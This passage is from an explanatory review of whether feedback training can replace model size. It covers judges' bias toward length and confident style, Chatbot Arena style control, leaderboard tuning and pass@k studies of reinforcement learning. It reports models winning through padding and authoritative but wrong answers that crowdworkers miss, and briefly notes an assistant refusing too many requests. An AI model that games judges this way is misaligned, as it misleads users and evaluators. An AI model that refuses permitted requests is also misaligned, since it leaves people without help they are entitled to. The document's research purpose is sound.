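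Some of the same researchers later found that preference training also works less well when the texts are poor. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the preferred output from each pair of outputs, then applied DPO to the same pairs. Some pairs came from OpenAI's 2020 summarization data, in which many of the preferred summaries were written by the small models of that time. Before this training, Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, won 41% of comparisons with summaries that labelers had preferred. After training on 230 of the human-judged pairs, it won only 20%. It needed about 6,000 pairs to return to its original win rate, and with 12,000 it reached 53%.

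Pairs of summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model and judged by a larger one worked better and cost about two cents each. Trained on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won up to 72% of comparisons, against at most 59% with the human-judged data. A language model also judged these comparisons, and it may have been biased toward summaries that resembled its own. In any case, human judgments did not make up for the weakness of the summaries being judged. Human sources also differed greatly in quality. Models trained on Reddit comments to give helpful advice, with votes as the measure of preference, performed worse than before training.

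### Imitating a model's own best outputs

A developer can also get better demonstrations without hiring writers by using the model's own best-of-N outputs, the ones a reward model scored highest. Fine-tuning on these outputs still uses the ordinary imitation loss, but the choice of texts contains information about people's preferences.

In theory this works very well. Take a model that writes good summaries 50% of the time, middling ones 30% and bad ones 20%, and let a perfect reward model choose the best of four. The choice is good unless all four are less than good, and bad only if all four are bad:

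good = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.8%, bad = 0.2⁴ = 0.2%, middling = 6.1%

With the rewards from the earlier example, a perfect imitator of these choices would beat the original mix 69% of the time, compared with 68% for the preference-trained policy. So the imitation loss does not have to limit a model's performance if the targets are good enough.

Evidence from real models partly supports this view. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when both reached the same average reward. A model that perfectly imitated the best-of-N summaries would therefore have done about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT model that matched Zhang and colleagues' freelance writers was trained to imitate people's demonstrations and highly scored model outputs.

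*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* shows a similar effect with very little data. The researchers had InstructGPT summarize 100 Reddit posts, wrote comments on how to improve each summary, and had the model produce 20 revisions. They kept the revision whose meaning was closest to the comment. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on either the first attempts or the chosen revisions, and compared everything with the Reddit users' own summaries:

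| Texts to imitate | Win rate of the texts | Win rate of GPT-3 after imitating them |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 39% | 44% ± 5 |
| Chosen revisions | 54% | 51% ± 5 |

GPT-3 without fine-tuning had a win rate of only 19%. Fine-tuning on better texts seems to have produced a better model, although with 100 test posts the difference between 44% and 51% could be chance. In both cases, the fine-tuned model's win rate was close to that of the texts it imitated.

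In larger tests, imitation lost some of the benefit of selection. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared several ways of training a model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs gave a win rate 3 to 6 percentage points below that of best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning with PPO did best, with a 55% win rate in human judgments. Fine-tuning on the preferred output in each pair did not improve on the model's original supervised training. In the example above, a model that perfectly imitated the better of two outputs would win 62% of comparisons, so the theory overestimates either how good the judgments are or how well the model imitates.

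### How much of the gap poor demonstrations explain

Poor demonstrations are a good explanation for the summarization result. The supervised models imitated Reddit users' summaries, which a small model trained with human feedback could beat, and better summaries were available for a few dollars each. No supervised model was trained on those better summaries. If summaries that beat the Reddit users' 67% of the time were good enough as demonstrations, such a model might well have closed most of the gap.

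They also partly explain why the small InstructGPT beat GPT-3, since GPT-3 did clearly better once it was trained to imitate labelers' demonstrations as well as web pages.

Faulty demonstrations are a much weaker explanation for the rest of the InstructGPT result. OpenAI selected and paid labelers to write the answers that trained the supervised model, and InstructGPT still beat that model 73.4% of the time at the same size. Perhaps those answers were still not good enough. But for the supervised model to match InstructGPT, the labelers would have had to write answers that beat their original ones by odds of about 2.8 to 1, assuming the model imitated the new answers as well as the old. Having the labelers choose among the model's answers, as OpenAI did, would have been much cheaper.

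## The view that judges reward length and style

If judges favor long, neatly formatted and confident answers, a model trained on their choices learns to write such answers and gets a higher win rate. A larger model trained only to imitate text lacks this advantage because its training never included the judges' choices. On this view, at least part of the advantage of feedback training over size comes from the judges' tastes and would disappear if they judged only substance.

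Stiennon and colleagues found that their feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries than the references, and that labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. When the same model had written both summaries in a pair, labelers chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time. This preference is weak, but a model that usually writes longer summaries benefits from it in most comparisons.

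### Comparing summaries at equal length

To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' comparisons. It works like the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra term:

log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = s(A) − s(B) + γ · log(length of A / length of B)

The new number γ, fitted along with the models' scores s, measures how much extra length helps. To estimate how two models would compare at equal length, we keep their scores and set the last term to zero, because the length ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero.

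This correction lowers the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate against the reference summaries from about 70% to about 65%, a drop of 0.23 in log-odds. If its summaries were 20% longer than the references, γ would be about 1.25, and doubling a summary's length would multiply its odds of winning by 2.4.

Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. If the same were true of the gap between the small feedback model and the 13-billion-parameter supervised model, the small model's estimated win rate against the large one would fall from 67% to 62%. In a plot of quality against summary length, the larger feedback model scored higher than both the supervised model and the reference summaries at every length.

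They also checked for copying, which had misled the labelers in 2019. The larger feedback model took 46% of its word pairs from the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. The smaller one took 53%, slightly more than its supervised counterpart. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the labelers' preference.

### When the correction removes real quality

A longer summary can win because it looks thorough or because it contains more of the post. The regression can't separate these effects, so setting the length term to zero removes both. This matters because the feedback models improved most on coverage.

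For the post about a first date at the beach, the feedback model's summary has 28 words and the supervised model's has 25. The longer summary adds useful facts, but it also ends with "Thanks!", which adds no information. The length correction treats every extra word the same. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, so a model that uses that space well deserves credit for it.

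The formula also assumes that extra length helps every model equally. For news articles, the researchers estimated the benefit separately for each model. An extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.38 points in the rating of the larger supervised Reddit model and 0.87 points in that of the feedback model. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer on average and scored 0.84 points higher. Length accounts for 0.18 points of this lead, or about a fifth, at the supervised model's rate, and 0.42 points, or half, at the feedback model's rate. Each extra character in the feedback model's summaries seems to have added more, which is itself a kind of quality.

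The correction can also remove too little, because any advantage from confident wording or a pleasant tone remains in the model's score unless it varies with length.

### Training a model only to write more

The limit of 48 tokens left little room for padding. Outputs could be longer in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter models, using three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-made preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD).

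"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted outputs into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. It then tried PPO without a reward model, giving the highest reward to outputs closest to a target length. It measured win rates against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model that training started from.

| Preference data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length groups | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length reward only |
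|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored content therefore did about as well as one learned from preferences. The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the outputs shorter, the share was 15%.

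These results are a serious warning, but they don't show that judges prefer outputs only for their length. The judges were language models prompted to stand in for people, and may have had their own bias toward length. Even so, when the researchers sampled eight outputs from the SFT model and kept the longest, those outputs won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, with an average of 141 tokens. The model trained on the length reward won 56% with shorter outputs, averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept this model from repeating itself, so it had to learn to be more descriptive to reach the target length.

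Much of the bias toward length came from the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The model predicted people's choices correctly 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Preference training can also improve answers while making them shorter. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, training produced outputs of 148 tokens, shorter than before any preference training, and these won 57% of comparisons with the outputs of standard PPO.

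OpenAI's summarization reward model depended less on length, giving the longer summary the higher score in only 54% to 60% of pairs. But its scores did exaggerate the labelers' preference for longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by making it longer, people preferred the new version 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher just as often. When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

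### Confident wording and missed errors

Padding is at least easy to see. An answer that is wrong but sounds sure of itself can get past a judge who is trying to be careful. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some of the models received a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked about 300 answers themselves. The percentages below are the shares of answers marked as containing each kind of error, leaving out refusals:

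| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Contradicts the prompt, crowdworkers | Contradicts the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. In cautious answers, crowdworkers found errors a little over half as often as the researchers did. The cautious answers were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they were the least accurate of the three kinds. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind and knew what they were looking for, but the gap for authoritative answers is too large to dismiss.

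Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated with how assertive the answers seemed, at 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in many other ways.

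Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a fairly clear answer. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a statement that the result depends on several factors, such as the cannonball's size and speed. The researchers suspected that the hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what the model knows. Labelers would then favor hedged answers, and the reward model would learn to do the same.

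The untrained crowdworkers rewarded confidence while the instructed labelers rewarded caution, so what judges favor depends partly on what they are told to look for. Developers can therefore use instructions to correct a bias, but they can also introduce one. Hosking and colleagues found that when people first checked an answer for specific errors, those errors had more influence on their overall ratings.

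### Rating a summary without reading the article

Summaries should be easier to judge than general answers, because the judge has the source text. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested whether judges use it. Crowdworkers rated summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5, once without seeing the article and once with it. They also rated how similar each summary was to a reference summary.

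Across 12 fine-tuned models, workers' average ratings of summaries with the article had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ratings without it, and 0.88 with average summary length. For individual summaries, a worker's rating with the article correlated more strongly with the same worker's rating without it (0.40) than with other workers' ratings with it (0.19). Seeing the article seems to have changed workers' first impressions little.

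In a second comparison, of four models and the references, the researchers included an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3:

| Source of summaries | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Share of the reference's facts included | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART, fine-tuned on references | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% | 69.5 |
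| BRIO, fine-tuned on references | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% | 66.4 |
| References | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 came first in both sets of ratings, although its summaries contained the fewest facts from the references. Length cannot explain why workers preferred it to BART, since the two models' summaries were equally long on average. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may be adapting to preferences unrelated to the article.

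The results show that a high rating from crowdworkers is weak evidence that a summary is faithful to its source. A well-written summary looks good even to someone who has not read the article. Stiennon and colleagues' more closely supervised labelers probably relied less on first impressions. The crowdworkers' ratings may still reflect more than style, because a model that writes clearly may also be good at choosing what to include. The share of the reference's facts that a summary contains is also a doubtful measure, because many of these references are poor.

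### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Length correction later became routine on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the site's Bradley–Terry regression: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature was measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

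Length mattered far more than the other three features. After LMSYS put all four on a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the others was above 0.031. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. Length alone could produce that win rate only if InstructGPT's answers were about four units longer, or if OpenAI's labelers cared far more about length than the Arena's voters did.

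Style control lowered two small models in particular, moving GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. So style had hidden part of the difference between these models and larger ones, as the sceptical view would predict. But style was not the only reason for GPT-4o-mini's success. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o-mini's many lists and line breaks. It also noted that Claude refused too many requests, which gave voters who wanted an answer good reason to vote against it.

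In 2025 the site's operator, Arena, added emoji and tone to the features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had jokingly asked the model to insult them. Both analyses used votes as they came in, without an experiment that varied only style, so they have the same weakness as the summarization study. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

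Other leaderboards adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the Arena was showing its style-controlled ranking by default in October 2026.

### Choosing and training models for one leaderboard

Developers can also adapt a model to the people who will judge it. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in the Arena. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was one of the models that fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for tone and emoji.

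Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. To measure this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point difference corresponds to a win rate of only about 52%, so such luck can change a model's rank but could not produce gaps as large as OpenAI's. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

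Their training experiment is more relevant to comparing feedback with size. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, with the same amount of training each time. The win rates are against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on difficult Arena prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
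|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any increase in knowledge. Part of the gain may come from style, but the model may also have become better at handling the kinds of requests Arena users make. Similarly, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 comes mostly from prompts like those InstructGPT was trained on, so it is weaker evidence about other uses.

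### Experts, rubrics and model judges

Using better-informed judges may not be enough to remove this bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji recommend scoring each quality separately, so that good style cannot make up for a false statement.

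Language models used as judges cost less than people and have similar weaknesses. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between such judges' preferences and more concrete measures of a model's behavior, such as its safety and knowledge. Several newer results on feedback training, including those of Singhal and colleagues, rely on model judges, so a bias shared by the judge and the training data could inflate them.

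A rubric makes a model judge look for specific faults, but the judge can still misidentify them. *FINEST* (2026) had a model list the errors in answers about sensitive topics, and five of the researchers reviewed its feedback. They considered 80.2% of the feedback acceptable, including feedback that reported too many errors. The model often criticized an answer for a gap in its argument, even though the answer filled that gap a few paragraphs later.

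### Preferences a reader would keep

Labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT, which defenders of the OpenAI results can cite as support. But this does not rule out a bias toward length or confidence, because most people probably like both.

Another reply is that the feedback summaries scored higher for accuracy as well as for coverage and overall quality. High accuracy ratings are harder to win through style, but style can still influence them. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers marked these as containing more factual errors, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Their poor general impression of the answers had lowered their accuracy ratings, and a good impression could raise them. OpenAI's labelers were less likely to make this mistake because they could check each claim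 against a short post.

The broadest reply is that style is part of what readers want. Clear headings help people find what they need in a long answer, and a friendly tone may be what someone asked for. A correction that removes every effect of style would treat preferences for these qualities as errors in judgment.

One can separate legitimate preferences from biases by asking whether readers would stand by their choice once they knew what had caused it. Someone who chose a longer summary because it mentioned an important fact would still choose it, but someone who chose an answer because it sounded sure would change their mind on learning that it was false. Most people would also stop preferring padded answers if they noticed that the padding took longer to read and told them nothing new.

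Whether people prefer longer answers can depend on the setting. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), people talked to voice assistants for ten minutes at a time, and one of their complaints was that the responses were too long. Listeners can't skip the dull parts of an answer as easily as readers can.

By this test, readers would probably keep much of their preference for the feedback summaries. The feedback model would still beat the references even if the whole effect of length were a bias, and some of that effect came from better coverage. Plain GPT-3 often failed to do what the customer had asked, and readers would not excuse that after thinking it over. The bias is a bigger worry when comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model. Both had learned to follow instructions, so length, tone and hedging could decide more of the votes.

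## The view that scale supplies ability and feedback selects from it

A small model can beat a large one if it already writes good answers some of the time and training teaches it to write them nearly every time. According to the selection hypothesis, feedback only raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce, while the ability to produce them comes from pretraining and grows with scale. If so, feedback could replace size only on tasks where the smaller model already has the ability to produce good answers.

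Suppose a small model writes a good summary on 20% of attempts and a large one on 40%. If a perfect judge picks the best of eight attempts by the small model, the result is good 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), about twice as often as a single attempt by the large model. Now suppose the task is a hard proof, which the small model gets right once in 10,000 attempts and the large one once in 20. The best of eight attempts by the small model is then right 0.08% of the time, while a single attempt by the large model is right 5% of the time.

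Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A policy that writes only good outputs must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from its starting model, where p is the share of the starting model's outputs that were good. This minimum is 1.6 for the small model's summaries and 9.2 for its proofs. If the policy never writes a correct proof during training, it never gets a reward for one.

### Size still mattered in the early experiments

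Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model clearly outperformed their 1.3-billion-parameter one. The hypothesis predicts this, because a larger model has better outputs for feedback to select from. But the larger model was also trained with a larger reward model, so part of its advantage may have come from more accurate rewards.

To test how much a reward model's size matters, the researchers trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons made a reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting labelers' choices. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, as much as tripling the number of comparisons would have (2^(1.8/1.1) = 3.1). Since the full set of comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time,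 a bigger reward model was an attractive alternative to more labels.

Larger reward models also evaluated summaries better. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, so that each action was attributed to the wrong person, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 97.2%. On news summaries, which neither had trained on, the smaller model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time, about four points less often than the larger one. Both had learned from human comparisons, so the difference must come mostly from their ability to understand text. Feedback training therefore depends on the scale of the reward model as well as the policy.

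### What prompts and imitation can change

If the base model already has the ability, a good prompt should bring much of it out. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) starts by measuring how much further training changes a model's choice of words, comparing each token in a chat model's answers with what the base model would have written at the same point. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 78% of positions and among its top three at 92%. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as those in transitional phrases and safety warnings.

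They then gave base models a fixed prompt with an instruction and as few as three example answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the prompted base models matched or beat versions of the same models trained with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. The earlier few-shot prompt for GPT-3 closed only about half of the gap in log-odds. The newer prompt may have done better because the base models had improved and the examples were written with more care for style.

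The token comparison is weaker evidence than the prompting results. At each position, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had begun, and a good opening makes the rest of an answer much easier to write. Changing a few tokens can also reverse an answer's meaning.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's quality a small model could acquire by copying its answers. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, and crowdworkers rated the small models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding showed that, on tasks the copied answers did not cover well, the small models had closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT.

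The small models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, but their answers often got facts wrong. Training on more ChatGPT answers of the same broad kind did not help much, but starting from a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers who wanted to catch up should build better base models.

Their models learned by imitation rather than from preference judgments, so the study does not test feedback training directly. It still supports the hypothesis by showing that models easily acquire style but not broad knowledge, and that crowdworkers can fail to notice the difference. LIMA's results with a thousand training examples fit the same pattern, and its developers also took them as evidence that ability comes from pretraining.

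### How many parameters feedback is worth

Because the small InstructGPT beat a model 135 times its size, it is tempting to say that feedback is worth more than 100 times the parameters. To check such a claim, one needs the quality of models without feedback at several sizes. The equivalent size N* is the size at which they would be as good as the feedback model. If quality rises steadily with the logarithm of size, two measurements are enough to estimate it:

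N* = N₁ · (N₂ / N₁)^[(q − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the models without feedback at sizes N₁ and N₂, and q is the quality of the feedback model. Quality can be an average rating, or a win rate or success rate converted to log-odds.

For the news summaries in the 2020 study, the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Base models with examples in their prompts were rated 4.11 at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.60 at 6.7 billion, and the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model was rated 4.86. The gain from feedback was 0.75 and the gain from size was 0.49, so the exponent is 0.75/0.49, or 1.53, and the feedback model is equivalent to a base model with 16 billion parameters, 12 times its own size. The models fine-tuned on Reddit summaries improved much less with size, from 4.26 to 4.41. With those models as the baseline, the exponent is 4 and the same feedback model is equivalent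 to a model about 700 times its size.

| Task | Model with feedback | Models without feedback | Equivalent size | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 1.3 billion | Base models with examples | 16 billion | 12 |
| Summarizing news | 1.3 billion | Supervised on Reddit summaries | 920 billion | 700 |
| Removing offensive words | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3 | 2.5 billion | 1.9 |
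| Removing offensive words | InstructGPT, 6.7 billion | GPT-3 | 4.5 billion | 0.7 |

The figure of 700 is unreliable because it comes from extending a line through two nearby points far beyond both. If the larger supervised model had scored 4.51 instead of 4.41, the multiple would have been about 50. But it is clear enough that the multiple is smaller where extra size does more for the models without feedback. On the word-removal task, feedback gave almost no benefit.

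Sometimes no increase in model size can match the effect of feedback training. Even a model that imitated the Reddit summaries perfectly would, when sampling from everything it had learned, write worse summaries than the small model trained with feedback.

The same dependence on the task shows up in newer work. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for the evidence needed to answer a complicated question. They used imitation followed by DPO, and preferred whichever search question led to more of the required evidence, so their training signal did not come from people's tastes. They compared it with a prompted model 15 times larger, after the same number of searches:

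| Benchmark | Evidence found, trained 8-billion model | Evidence found, prompted model 15 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| StrategyQA | 85.0% | 80.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.9% | 92.4% |

Training helped more than a 15-fold increase in model size on two benchmarks and less on the third. When each model decided when to stop searching, the smaller one led only on MuSiQue, though it asked fewer questions on all three. It had learned to choose questions better than it had learned to decide when to stop. The extra evidence did little to improve the final answers, which a separate, fixed model wrote.

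Feedback is well suited to improving summaries of a given text because the facts are in the prompt. A model with modest knowledge can find them, and the judge's preferences mainly train it to choose which ones to include.

Recalling facts is different. Suppose a model has no information about a stranger's birthday. It will guess the date correctly about once in 365 attempts, and a judge who knows the date can reward that answer, but this teaches the model only that one birthday. Feedback can teach the model to admit that it does not know, which readers may well prefer to a wrong date, but a larger model trained on more text may have learned the date.

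In a long proof, errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 0.5% of 50-step proofs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36%. Rewarding finished proofs can improve the first model, but it will have very few successes to learn from. Scale makes each step more reliable before this training begins.

### Success within k attempts

Math and programming allow a stricter test of whether training adds ability, because a program can check each answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. RLVR uses no labelers or reward model, so its results provide no evidence about human preferences. Like RLHF, it trains the policy on its own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more probable.

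A single attempt measures how reliably a model solves a problem. To find out whether it can solve the problem at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They usually draw more attempts than k, to reduce the influence of luck. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

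Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it might solve the first on 90% of attempts and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) would rise from 6% to 45%, but the share of problems it would be expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

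Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this with real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on problems ranging from school math to competition questions. The trained models did better at small k, in some cases by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results.

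A model with many attempts may hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school math problems that each model found hardest. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses are hardly a concern for programs, because the code has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base models, and concluded that current RLVR makes models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand what it could solve. This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues, who found that training on copied answers failed to help mainly on tasks those answers did not cover.

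Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, showed that a base model can do much better with no training at all. They sampled whole solutions from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

With α at 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature at each token has a different effect. Suppose one opening has a probability of 55%, divided equally among five solutions, and another has 45% and leads to a single solution. Sharpening token by token with the same α gives the first opening a probability of 69%, whereas sharpening whole solutions gives the second 98%, because its one solution is about four times as probable as any of the others.

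On a set of competition problems, the sampling method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter math model from about 50% to 75%, compared with 79% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On programming tasks, which that training had not covered, sampling did slightly better than reinforcement learning. Sampling takes much more computation per answer because it repeatedly rewrites parts of a solution and keeps the changes that fit the sharpened distribution. The idea also seems to work better for math than for prose, where Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had little success with it.

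### Replies to the selection hypothesis

What a language model "could already produce" is hard to define, because the model gives every text some probability above zero and so could produce anything with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. The hypothesis is therefore about outputs that are uncommon but not astronomically rare, and the dispute is over whether training can make astronomically rare outputs merely uncommon.

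Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model failed however many attempts it made. The gains depended on the task and grew with longer training. Where the base model was already strong, training sometimes only made it more consistent. This may explain why Yue and colleagues, who tested mostly familiar kinds of math, saw no new abilities.

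Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, challenged the measurement. They counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, with another language model as the checker. On recent competition problems, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tried. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest otherwise, but they covered too few problems to settle the question. On the hardest competition problems, the reasoning was sound for 5 of the 6 problems the base model solved and 4 of the 6 the trained model solved.

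*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues for training that follows a planned sequence of problems. The sequence could matter because easier problems can teach skills that a harder one requires. Suppose a problem requires three tricks, and the model finds each of them on one attempt in 20. It solves the problem on one attempt in 8,000, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If easier problems first teach the model to find each trick half the time, it will solve the hard one on one attempt in eight.

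At each stage of this example, training only selects among what the model can already do, yet the final model solves a problem that the base model would almost never solve. Repeated selection can therefore add ability in any practical sense, so the strict form of the hypothesis is probably wrong for long, well-planned training on checkable problems. It still describes the shorter runs that Yue and colleagues studied well.

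The hypothesis that feedback selects from existing abilities is more plausible when the feedback comes from human preferences. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and InstructGPT's further training used very little compute compared with pretraining. Judges also compare whole answers without an answer key, so their feedback is least informative on problems too hard for them to tell which answer is right.

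### More feedback or more pretraining

If feedback selects from a fixed stock of abilities, its benefits should level off as developers scale it up. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Does RLHF Scale?* by varying the sizes of the policy and the reward model, the amount of training data and the number of responses sampled per prompt. More varied training data improved the reward model. Sampling more responses per prompt helped at first, but the gains soon leveled off, and larger reward models improved the policy only modestly. They concluded that RLHF uses additional compute less efficiently than pretraining does.

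They also found that larger policies gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. A reward model of fixed size may be unable to distinguish a strong policy's good answers from its very good ones. Feedback helped the larger model more in the 2020 news summaries, but the two findings are compatible because Stiennon and colleagues enlarged the reward model along with the policy.

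The opposite experiment keeps feedback training and greatly increases pretraining. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes as the company's largest model so far and an advance in pretraining. Both GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o were also trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% of everyday questions, 63% of professional ones and 57% of creative tasks.

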